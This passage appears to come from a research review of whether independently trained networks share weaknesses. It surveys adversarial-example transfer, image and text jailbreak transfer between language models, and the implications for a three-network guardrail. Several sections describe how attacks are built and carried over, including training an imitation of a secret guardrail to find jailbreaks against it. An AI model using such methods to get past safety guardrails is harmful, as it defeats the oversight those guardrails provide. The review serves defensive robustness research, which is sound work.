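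The calibration problem affects these scores, because they are raw and models of this size typically have thousands of units per layer. It does not clearly explain the reversal, because the trained and untrained models have the same number of units, so width alone would inflate both scores. But the chance level also depends on how evenly activity is spread across the units, which training changes. Only shuffling the problems would show how much of the gap remains after correcting for chance.

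Neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable to this problem, and it showed the same reversal, with 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. With five neighbours and 800 problems, chance would give only 0.006. The untrained networks' representations are therefore similar, but perhaps only in how they reflect the surface of the text. Random weights tend to give similar texts similar representations, so two science questions in the same format could be neighbours in every untrained network, although none of them has learned any science. Gröger and colleagues note that when inputs come in groups, such as these four sets of problems, the shuffling has to account for the groups.

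In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) made a similar comparison with one pair of models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. The inputs were pairs of related concepts chosen to look different in writing, and this time the two measures disagreed.

| Comparison | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang, CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
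| Usama and Chang, neighbour overlap | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit, neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal in CKA to a few very large activations, which distort CKA more in trained networks. Measured by neighbour overlap, training made the two models three to six times as similar. The most likely reason for the difference from Usama and Chang's result is that short, dissimilar words have little surface similarity for an untrained network to reflect. Nobody has tested this directly, so the claim that learning makes networks less similar is not well established. The results do show that a high similarity score does not necessarily reflect anything the networks have learned.

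### Same representation, different reasoning?

Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models read a problem in similar ways but reason about it differently.

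Width can't be the only reason the early layers score high, since the late layers are just as wide and score much lower. But a few large activations could affect early and late scores differently, and Usama and Chang do not report calibrated scores for either. Late layers also prepare the output in each model's own token vocabulary, so they might differ even if the models reasoned in the same way. The gap in scores is therefore better evidence that the models' late representations differ than that their reasoning differs.

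In another test, the models' representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). CKA rises when there are fewer inputs, so the score of 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved is weak evidence. Group size probably doesn't explain the main result, because the groups of hard and easy problems were similar in size and neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. In a separate test of models without instruction training, the hard problems still scored higher although there were more of them. Mathematics was an exception, with more similarity on easy problems.

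Pairs of models had more similar representations, on average, when their answers differed (CKA 0.951) than when their answers matched (CKA 0.906). Usama and Chang therefore advise developers to choose ensemble members by differences in their outputs rather than in their representations.

A classifier trained to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly predicted the same for another model with 66% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the shared signal was weak. Removing this information from the activations, to test whether the models use it, changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, so the models hardly depended on it.

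### Moving a thought from one model to another

A stronger test is to take the activations that a question produces in one model, translate them, and insert them into another model. Cárdenas Piepereit did this with four small open models. For three pairs of models, a trained translator identified the correct question out of 20 between 45% and 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. It did no better than chance when the target was FLAN-T5, which has a different architecture.

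Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activations while the second model responded to an almost empty prompt. If the transfer worked, the response should resemble the original question more than any of the other 19 questions. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, this happened in 7 of 30 trials, and never when the inserted activations came from the wrong question. It never happened with Mistral as the target, although the translator had worked at least as well for Mistral as for Phi-3.

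Even the successful transfers were loose. For example, activations from a question about the square of 9 led Phi-3 to write about the area of a triangle. One positive result from 30 trials is modest evidence, and the failures with Mistral could be due to the choice of layer or to weight compression. Still, the experiment is an example of two models whose representations match well enough to translate but not for one model to act on the other's.

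### Do networks share individual features?

Two networks can arrange inputs in the same way overall without having any individual neurons in common. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and searched the other models for neurons that were active on the same tokens. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best matches was at least 0.5 higher than expected from randomly mixed neurons.

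In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 4% in the small model. Most of the universal neurons had a clear function. For example, one was active after a comma and another in medical texts. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that more than 80% of such neurons stay universal at later stages of training, and that disabling them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

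The networks may have learned the same things despite the low percentage. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned the same low-dimensional spaces but represented them along different axes. A concept may depend on one neuron in one network and on a combination of 50 in another. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in small language models trained from four seeds, with some unexplained differences in detail.

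Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts that are spread across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and describes each activation pattern as a sum of only a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept that people can recognise, such as legal citations. If the features were a network's true building blocks, comparing two networks' lists would show which concepts they share.

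The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network depend on the autoencoder's own random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and the same text. The two autoencoders shared 30% of their roughly 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, and 42% of roughly 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single autoencoder probably misses some concepts that the network represents.

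Each comparison used only one language model, so these differences come from the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that features are a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of what it uses. Anyone comparing two guardrail networks this way would first have to compare two autoencoders trained on the same network, or they might mistake a difference between autoencoders for a difference between networks. A network may also have a concept of deception even if one autoencoder's list of features doesn't include it.

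Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose did. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though they used a looser definition of a match and a smaller list of features than Paulo and Belrose. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

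Removing the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions and the reconstruction of its activations much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Individually they rarely reappeared across runs, but as a group they covered much the same region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders often divide the same region in different ways, much as two maps of the same plain can have axes that point in different directions.

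### What do shared concepts mean for a guardrail?

A network cannot have a hidden objective of favouring payments to a particular company unless it can distinguish that company from others. If all three guardrail networks encode that distinction, the same training pressure could teach all three to favour the company. Shared concepts also make shared errors possible, for example if all three networks group a new kind of fraud with ordinary invoices.

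But an objective is a way of using concepts, and similarity measures capture little about how a network uses its concepts. Suppose that two guardrail networks have identical activations in their last hidden layer, and that each calculates a harm score as a weighted sum of them. If one network's weights are the negatives of the other's, it scores an action as harmful whenever the other scores it as safe. Their neighbour overlap and CKA at that layer would still both be 1. Stitching would also work perfectly, because the second network's final step would receive the same activations from either network.

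Philosophers have a similar argument about what a representation means. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that an internal state may correlate with many things at once. A state that occurs when a person sees a dog might also occur when they see a horse in poor light, so the correlation alone doesn't tell us what the state represents. On the theories Landau and Keren favour, that depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. They conclude that similarity between networks does not establish what any of them represents. For example, a guardrail network's response to large payments could serve to detect theft or to let it through.

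Low similarity doesn't show that two networks will make different errors either, because they can reach the same wrong answer from different representations. Usama and Chang cite a mathematical proof that representational similarity and behavioural similarity can be completely independent. Researchers therefore have to test directly whether networks with similar representations are also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, or share an internal direction for misaligned behaviour. For the guardrail, a developer would have to change the representation of a concept inside each network and see how that network's verdict changes, or check which dangerous actions all three networks miss.

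## Why do adversarial examples made for one network fool another?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a network misjudges it. The alteration is slight, and people often can't see it. Although the attacker tailors it to one network, a separately trained network often makes the same mistake, which researchers call transfer. Unlike similarity between representations, transfer is direct evidence of shared weaknesses.

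### How researchers discovered transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that tiny alterations could make an image network misclassify almost any picture. To test whether the exact alterations were specific to a single training run, they split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and gave every network the images altered to fool one of them. The table shows each network's error rate, which was about 2% for all three on unaltered images.

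| Network | Smallest alteration that fools the original | Alteration about 1.6 times as large | Random noise of the larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Different layer sizes, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer sizes, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest alterations hardly affected the network trained on other images, but somewhat larger ones fooled it 43% of the time. Across all pairs of networks trained on different halves of the data, this rate ranged from 22% to 50%.

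### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. If each of n inputs changes by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the total, the total grows by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The total can therefore grow a lot when n is very large, even if ε is tiny.

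Suppose a linear classifier checks scanned invoices of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and flags an invoice as forged if its score is above zero. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and one forged invoice scores 1. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, to −9, so the classifier no longer flags the invoice. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.1.

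A second classifier also gives the invoice a score of 1, and its weights have the same sign as the first one's on 60% of the pixels. The same alteration lowers its score by 6 on those pixels and raises it by 4 on the others. The score ends at −1, so the second classifier passes the invoice too. If p is the share of weights with matching signs, the score falls by εmn(2p − 1). The alteration fools both classifiers even though they are not very similar, because it moves the first score much further than necessary.

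Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common neural network designs behave almost linearly, and that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. When a neural network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When the neural network and a less linear kind of network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. Wrong answers chosen at random would match 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

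An ensemble of twelve networks that differed only in their random seed had an error rate of 91.1% on images altered to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% on images altered to fool just one member. Knowing the other eleven networks therefore helped the attacker very little. The alterations were fairly large, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits.

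### Patterns that predict well but that people don't notice

The linear account leaves open why separate training runs arrive at similar weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace this to the data. A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

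E[y × f(x)] > 0,

which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted alteration to each input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but small alterations can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network has no more reason to use a dog's ears than a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

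The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the pictures.
2. They altered each training picture slightly so that this network put it in the next class on the list. For example, it classified an altered dog as a frog, although people would still see a dog.
3. They gave each altered picture the new class as its label. To a person, every label in the resulting training set looks wrong.
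4. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with correct labels.

The new network classified 43.7% of the ordinary pictures correctly. Guessing would score 10%, and a normally trained network scored 95.3%. If the new network had learned only what people see, it would have labelled dogs as frogs and scored close to zero. It must have learned to recognise real frogs from the patterns that the alterations had added to pictures of dogs.

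When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, accuracy was higher, at 63.3%, but this is weaker evidence because Gabriel Goh showed that the alterations can then add faint traces of visible features too. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this can't explain the 43.7%, because in that version the visible features point to the wrong class. Another critic suggested that the new network was merely copying the first one. Engstrom and colleagues answer that they do claim the new network copies the first one's features, and that this would not help on ordinary pictures unless those features were predictive.

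If two networks use the same non-robust features, an alteration that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the pictures with wrong-looking labels. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often the first network's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This fits the theory's prediction, though five architectures are a small sample.

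*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are useful in general. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. If they help only with some kinds of training, attacks should transfer less well between networks trained in different ways.

Another proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. An input change that affects one concept then also affects those that overlap with it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in artificial settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*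 (2025) tests the idea in small models and in one standard image network. If this explanation is right, networks trained on similar data would share weaknesses even if those weaknesses did not correspond to any predictive pattern in the images.

### Accidents of a single network

Some adversarial examples do not transfer. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained from different initial weights. He then tested them on a newly trained network not used in the search. The table gives results for two ways of limiting the size of an alteration.

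| Alteration | Fools the original network | Fools a new network in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary, limit on the total | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on the total | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with labels that looked wrong to people. When the training pictures had the ordinary alterations, limited per pixel, the new network classified 23.7% of normal pictures correctly. When they had his own alterations, it classified only 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, so it had learned from the features people see. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result. They had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and the examples that taught a new network nothing useful were also the ones that did not transfer.

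We can use these figures to estimate how well a guardrail of three networks from one recipe would resist an attack designed for one of them. Ordinary alterations under the per-pixel limit fool each of the other two networks 52.1% of the time. They fool both at most 52.1% of the time and, because some alterations transfer more readily than others, at least 0.521² = 27%. Nakkiran's alterations fool both at most 0.8% of the time. The guardrail therefore protects well against attacks that exploit the quirks of a single network but poorly against ordinary attacks.

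Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured this contrast in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different seeds and recorded how much each alteration changed the four networks' average output. A value near 0 means the alteration exploits a blind spot of the attacked network, and a value of 1 means it changes the other four's output as much as replacing a picture of one class with a real picture of another. Many of the smallest successful alterations exploited blind spots, but beyond a certain size most used features that the networks shared.

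Adversarial examples designed not to transfer were also more fragile. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, about 86% of these returned to their correct class, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their false one.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ is the probability that a new run of the recipe fails on a given input. It is close to 0 for an adversarial example that exploits a seed-dependent blind spot, and closer to 1 for one that exploits a shared feature. Crawford and colleagues expect most cases to fall between the two.

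### How many weaknesses do two networks share?

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which an alteration of a given size fools a network. If fooling a nearly linear network takes only a fraction α of the strongest direction's effect, there are about 1/α² such directions, or about 44 when α = 0.15.

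Tramèr and colleagues compared two simple networks that read handwritten digits and found an average of 44.28 such directions on the first, of which 24.87 also worked on the second. For two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, they found an average of 15.18, of which 2.24 also worked on the second. The convolutional networks thus shared a much smaller fraction of their weaknesses, but an attacker needs only one direction that works on both.

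They also measured how far an image of a digit must be altered before a network changes its answer. In the direction of an attack, the average distance to that point was 1.64, and the distance for a second network differed by only 0.32. An alteration about 20% larger than needed to fool the first network will therefore often fool the second too, which fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their alterations.

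However, adversarial examples don't always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then marked every image by giving two central pixels the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A linear model can't use this mark because neither pixel alone predicts the digit, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and identify the digit from the sign of the product. After training on the marked images, both models were still easy to fool, but an attack on one no longer worked on the other. An attacker could still fool both by combining the two attacks.

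### Pictures that jailbreak one model and no other

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. In a common design, a vision network encodes the picture and a small trained adapter converts the result into activations for a language model. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 such models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* to see whether a picture altered to jailbreak one would also jailbreak others. The pictures always worked on the model they were made for and almost never on another, even if both had the same vision network or the same language model.

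The pictures worked only on near-copies of the attacked model. On models with the same starting weights as the attacked model and some additional training data, they raised the harmfulness score of the answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Pictures made against eight close relatives of a model generally worked almost perfectly on it, but never on a model trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable pictures are impossible.

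These results are less reassuring if the attacker has access to every model, because the models' different weaknesses then no longer protect an ensemble. A single image could jailbreak eight models at once, and finding it took about as many steps as finding one for a single model.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Imagine two networks that always give the same output, although the second network's internal activations are a rotated version of the first's. Any altered input that fools one must fool the other. But suppose that someone adds a change δ directly to the activations. If w stands for the first network's final weights and Q for the rotation, the output changes by

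w · δ in the first network and w · (Qδ) in the second.

With a random rotation, the second effect is equally likely to help or hinder the attacker. For the strongest attack on the first network, the second effect is on average about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the first, where H is the number of dimensions, or 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions.

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten image networks that differed only in their seed. Adversarial changes to the image often transferred between networks, but changes to the activations hardly ever did, except sometimes in the first layer. Attacks on a language model's activations also failed on other language models, but they worked across 13 versions of one Llama model at different stages of fine-tuning. The versions' activations pointed in nearly the same directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05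 for separately developed models.

Some of those separately developed pairs had CKA scores as high as 0.99. But CKA ignores rotation, and a rotation is enough to stop an attack on the activations, so a high score is not evidence that such attacks will transfer.

This is harder to apply to pictures, because a picture is also an input. Gupta and colleagues argue that altering a picture in these models acts more like changing the activations, since each adapter encodes pictures in its own way. In support, they found that attacks transferred when they altered the adapter's output instead of the picture. Text jailbreaks also transferred between models of this kind, although success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Transfer seems to depend on whether the networks process the altered thing in the same way, not on whether it is technically an input. A guardrail's networks would all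 read the same description of an action, and attacks transfer on that kind of input.

### Which networks share the most?

Recent work suggests that making individual networks harder to fool can make them more alike. In adversarial training, developers include adversarial examples in the training data. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) applied this method to 36 architectures and found that adversarial examples made for the resulting networks transferred much better than those made for ordinary ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an input different classifiers were most sensitive to. It found almost no overlap between ordinary classifiers but consistent overlap between adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed.

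A likely reason is that adversarial training removes many accidental blind spots, so the remaining attacks must use shared features. Crawford and colleagues found that adversarial training protected against blind spots but failed once alterations were large enough to change predictive features. A developer who uses it to harden all three guardrail networks may make each one safer but gain less from having three.

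Shared pre-training also affects transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied networks that detect AI-generated images and found that transfer depended heavily on how the two detectors were related. Shared architecture mattered more for one type of attack, while shared pre-training and training data mattered more for another. An attack may therefore fail to transfer only because the attacker developed it on the wrong network. A guardrail that survives attacks developed on one outside model could still fail against attacks developed on a model that shares the guardrail's pre-training.

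### A weakness that nobody built in

Like the ink marks in skin lesion diagnosis, a non-robust feature can mislead every network trained on the same data, but people may never notice it. Suppose most genuine invoices in the training data came from one accounting program, which leaves a faint pattern in the spacing of the text. All three guardrail networks may well learn that this pattern predicts a genuine invoice. A forged invoice with the same spacing could then pass all three because of a data-determined weakness that nobody built into them.

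The features a network learns depend on its architecture as well as its data. Engstrom and colleagues point out that some predictive features may be learnable only by certain architectures, as with the marked digits that a linear model could not use. To avoid the weakness, the developer would need training data in which the spacing predicts nothing, or a training recipe that can't use it.

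## Do jailbreaks that work on one language model work on others?

Jailbreaks are roughly the language-model equivalent of adversarial examples for image networks. They also transfer between separately trained models, but unreliably. Models that represent text similarly tend to share weaknesses, but even two models trained on the same data can differ noticeably in which jailbreaks work on them.

### From universal attacks to unreliable ones

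An early result suggested that the same jailbreaks might work on all language models. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find text strings that made open models comply with harmful requests, and some of these strings also worked on commercial models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that strings found on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

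Those models are long out of date, and later attempts had mixed results. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe transfer as highly inconsistent, especially against models with extensive safety training. They cite Schaeffer and colleagues, whose image jailbreaks almost never transferred, and Meade, Patel and Reddy's *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024).

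Cai and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks transfer from large models to small ones. They generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts against three large models and gave them to six small models with 125 million to 1 billion weights. Success varied widely with the small model and the type of attack. Jailbreaks often led to at least a few unsafe answers, while harmless prompts almost never did.

One defence relies on the idea that a prompt that jailbreaks a small model may well jailbreak a large one too. A small model drafts 20 answers to each prompt, and a safety classifier blocks the prompt if it flags more than 15% of the answers. Compared with a classifier that reads only the prompt, this reduced the failure rate by an average of 57% for one type of attack but only 8% for another. Both methods accepted 98% of harmless prompts. These results are not a clean test of transfer, because at least one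 of the small models, OPT-125M, had no safety training, and a model that never learned to refuse can give an unsafe answer without any jailbreak.

### Do similar models have similar weaknesses?

Angell and colleagues studied what determines whether a jailbreak transfers. They applied 33 types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt ten times. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. A prompt's strength against a model is its average score over the ten answers, and the prompt succeeds if at least one of them scores 0.5 or higher.

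For each pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's strength against one model predicted its success on the other. The measure is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger against the first than a prompt that failed on the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. They compared this with the nearest-neighbour overlap between the two models' representations of 10,000 prompts, all harmless so that the overlap would not simply reflect how the models refuse.

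Jailbreaks never transferred poorly between models with very similar representations, but they also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so low similarity did not guarantee different weaknesses. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were versions of Llama with 70 billion weights.

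Models that represent text similarly are often related, with much the same training data and safety training. Either could cause both the similar representations and the vulnerability to the same jailbreaks, so the correlation alone doesn't show that similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer.

### Making one model imitate another

Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity themselves. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher model from a different family, using the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The training data contained none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

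Similarity between the teacher and student models rose in all three pairs tested. With Gemma 2 as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 as the student, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours to sharing about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the student now worked better on the teacher, whatever the threshold for "strong". New attacks optimised against the student also transferred better than attacks optimised against the original model.

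This supports a causal interpretation because the teacher did not change and the student kept its architecture and pre-training. The student changed only through a short period of extra training, so something in that training must have raised transfer. If jailbreaks exploited only the gaps in each model's own safety training, learning to imitate harmless answers should have made little difference to transfer.

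It is less certain which part of the extra training mattered. Each of the 10,329 prompts worked exactly as well on the teacher as before, so for these prompts the average rose only because different ones were now strong against the student. The student may have acquired the teacher's weaknesses, as Angell and colleagues conclude. But the added refusals may also have made the student harder to jailbreak, so only prompts powerful enough to work on most models still counted as strong. Training the same student on a third model's harmless answers would help separate these explanations.

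If this conclusion is right, a guardrail network trained on another's outputs will pick up some of the other network's weaknesses, even if all those outputs are harmless. An attacker could also train an imitation of a secret guardrail and search the imitation for jailbreaks to use against the original.

### 150 models that differ in known ways

The 20 models in that study differed in many respects at once. Chang and colleagues instead varied the pre-training data, the pre-training run and the post-training order separately. They started with 75 base models from a public collection, each with 1 billion weights, covering 25 pre-training datasets with three seeds per dataset. They post-trained each base model twice, using the same examples in a different order, which gave 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, each prompt 20 times, and a classifier identified the refusals.

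Each model therefore has a profile of 3,212 numbers, one for each prompt, giving the share of its answers that did not refuse. Chang and colleagues measured how strongly the profiles of two models correlate. With only 20 answers per prompt, random variation would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly, so they corrected for it:

corrected correlation = r / √(q_A × q_B).

Here r is the raw correlation, and q_A is the correlation we would expect between model A's profile and a second profile from 20 fresh answers per prompt. For example, if two models each have q = 0.945, a raw correlation of 0.93 between them becomes 0.984.

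The table gives the averages. A prompt reliably works on a model if at least 90% of the answers comply.

| What the two models share | Correlation between profiles | If a prompt reliably works on one, how often it does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The pre-training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The pre-training data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The correlations followed this order in all 25 datasets. The large gap between the first two rows also appeared in smaller models with 150 million and 300 million weights. It persisted when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, so classifier error alone does not explain it.

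A developer who tests only one model may also misidentify the most dangerous attack. Many of the prompts used one of 91 templates, general formats that can hold any request. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on its post-trained copy in 67% of pairs, but this fell to 27% when the second model came from another pre-training run on the same data. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other run's model a quarter of the time.

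The profiles are distinctive enough that, given one post-trained copy, Chang and colleagues could always pick out the other from among the 75 pre-training runs. With a random set of 50 prompts, they succeeded 98% of the time.

### The seed or the run?

To test whether the seed explains the differences between runs, Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed. In test runs that shared a seed, tiny numerical differences appeared after the first training step. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed.

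The jailbreak profiles of models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for models trained on the same dataset with different seeds. In a separate test, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. A developer therefore can't reproduce a particular run by using its seed again.

### Which jailbreaks work, and how many

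The pre-training data affected how often jailbreaks succeeded more than it affected which ones succeeded. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average vulnerability, the pre-training run for 32% and the post-training order for 19%. A correlation between profiles doesn't reflect differences in average vulnerability. If one model complies 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their profiles still correlate perfectly.

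The 49% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70%. The dataset's share was only 23% when a second classifier judged the answers. The main classifier also misclassified many refusals as compliance. It put the jailbreak success rate at 53%, but a correction based on human labels lowered the rate to 28%.

### How much of the pattern is common?

Chang and colleagues emphasise that the pre-training run matters much more than the data, but the correlation between models that share neither is still high, at 0.779. Both can be true if each profile is the sum of four unrelated parts, because the correlation between two models is then the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common.

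| Part of the profile | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all 150 models | 0.779 | 77.9% |
| Specific to the dataset | 0.811 − 0.779 | 3.2% |
| Specific to the pre-training run | 0.984 − 0.811 | 17.3% |
| Specific to the post-training order | 1 − 0.984 | 1.6% |

Most of the pattern is shared by all the models, and most of the rest is specific to a single run. The large shared part is also consistent with the strong transfer that Angell and colleagues found between some dissimilar models.

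Models respond similarly to jailbreaks partly because some prompts are generally more effective than others. In one group of 1,212 prompts, each combined one of the 91 templates with one of 300 requests. For each model, Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The correlation between models with different pre-training data fell from 0.741 to 0.365, while post-trained copies of one run still correlated at 0.946. So about half of the agreement between unrelated models on these prompts came from templates and requests that work well or badly in general. A template that works well in general exploits a weakness the models share, similar to a non-robust feature that every image network learns.

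Another part comes from the post-training data, which were the same for all 150 models. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with other public safety data, models from the same pre-training run correlated at only 0.558 with their earlier versions, compared with 0.814 for models from different runs with the same safety data. The finding that the pre-training run matters most therefore applies only when the post-training data stay the same.

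Nearly all of this drop came from prompts in one collection, WildJailbreak, whose training examples were among those replaced. The correlation was 0.390 on that collection and 0.821 on the remaining prompts. The earlier models had been trained on that style of jailbreak and the new ones had not, so the drop may overstate how much new safety data would lower the correlation on unfamiliar attacks.

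The experiment also used only one architecture. And the 25 datasets are not very different from one another, since many are filtered versions or mixtures of the same few collections of text. Training on one unusually strict selection of documents gave an average correlation of only 0.647 with models trained on the other datasets, so data that differ more might matter more than 3.2%.

### What differs inside the models?

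Earlier research found that refusal in language models depends largely on one direction in their activations (a weighted combination of a layer's units). Chang and colleagues found such a direction in 12 of their models, which came from three pre-training runs on one dataset. When they removed it, compliance with plainly harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% on average.

A direction taken from one run had almost no effect on another, because the directions of different runs were nearly perpendicular. But after a rotation aligned the two models' activations, the other run's direction was on average 90% as effective as the model's own. The runs had therefore learned much the same mechanism in different coordinates, like the rotated networks that Gupta and colleagues describe.

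The runs also differed in how strongly each prompt activated this direction. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues changed only this value in one model to match a model from another run. This closed about half of the gap between the correlation for different runs and that for post-trained copies. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts made the models less alike. Much of the difference between runs thus seems to be in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal, though this experiment covered only one dataset.

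### What does this mean for three guardrail networks?

Suppose the guardrail networks shared weaknesses to the same degree as these models, where a guardrail network fails by approving a dangerous action and a model fails by complying with a harmful request. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that would reliably get past every network. The figures for one network and for independent failures can be calculated from the other figures.

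| Networks | Prompts that reliably get past all of them |
|---|---|
| One | about 22% |
| Two post-trained copies of one base model | 16.2% |
| Two pre-training runs on the same data | 13.2% |
| Two pre-training runs on different data | 12.7% |
| Two whose failures are independent | about 5% |

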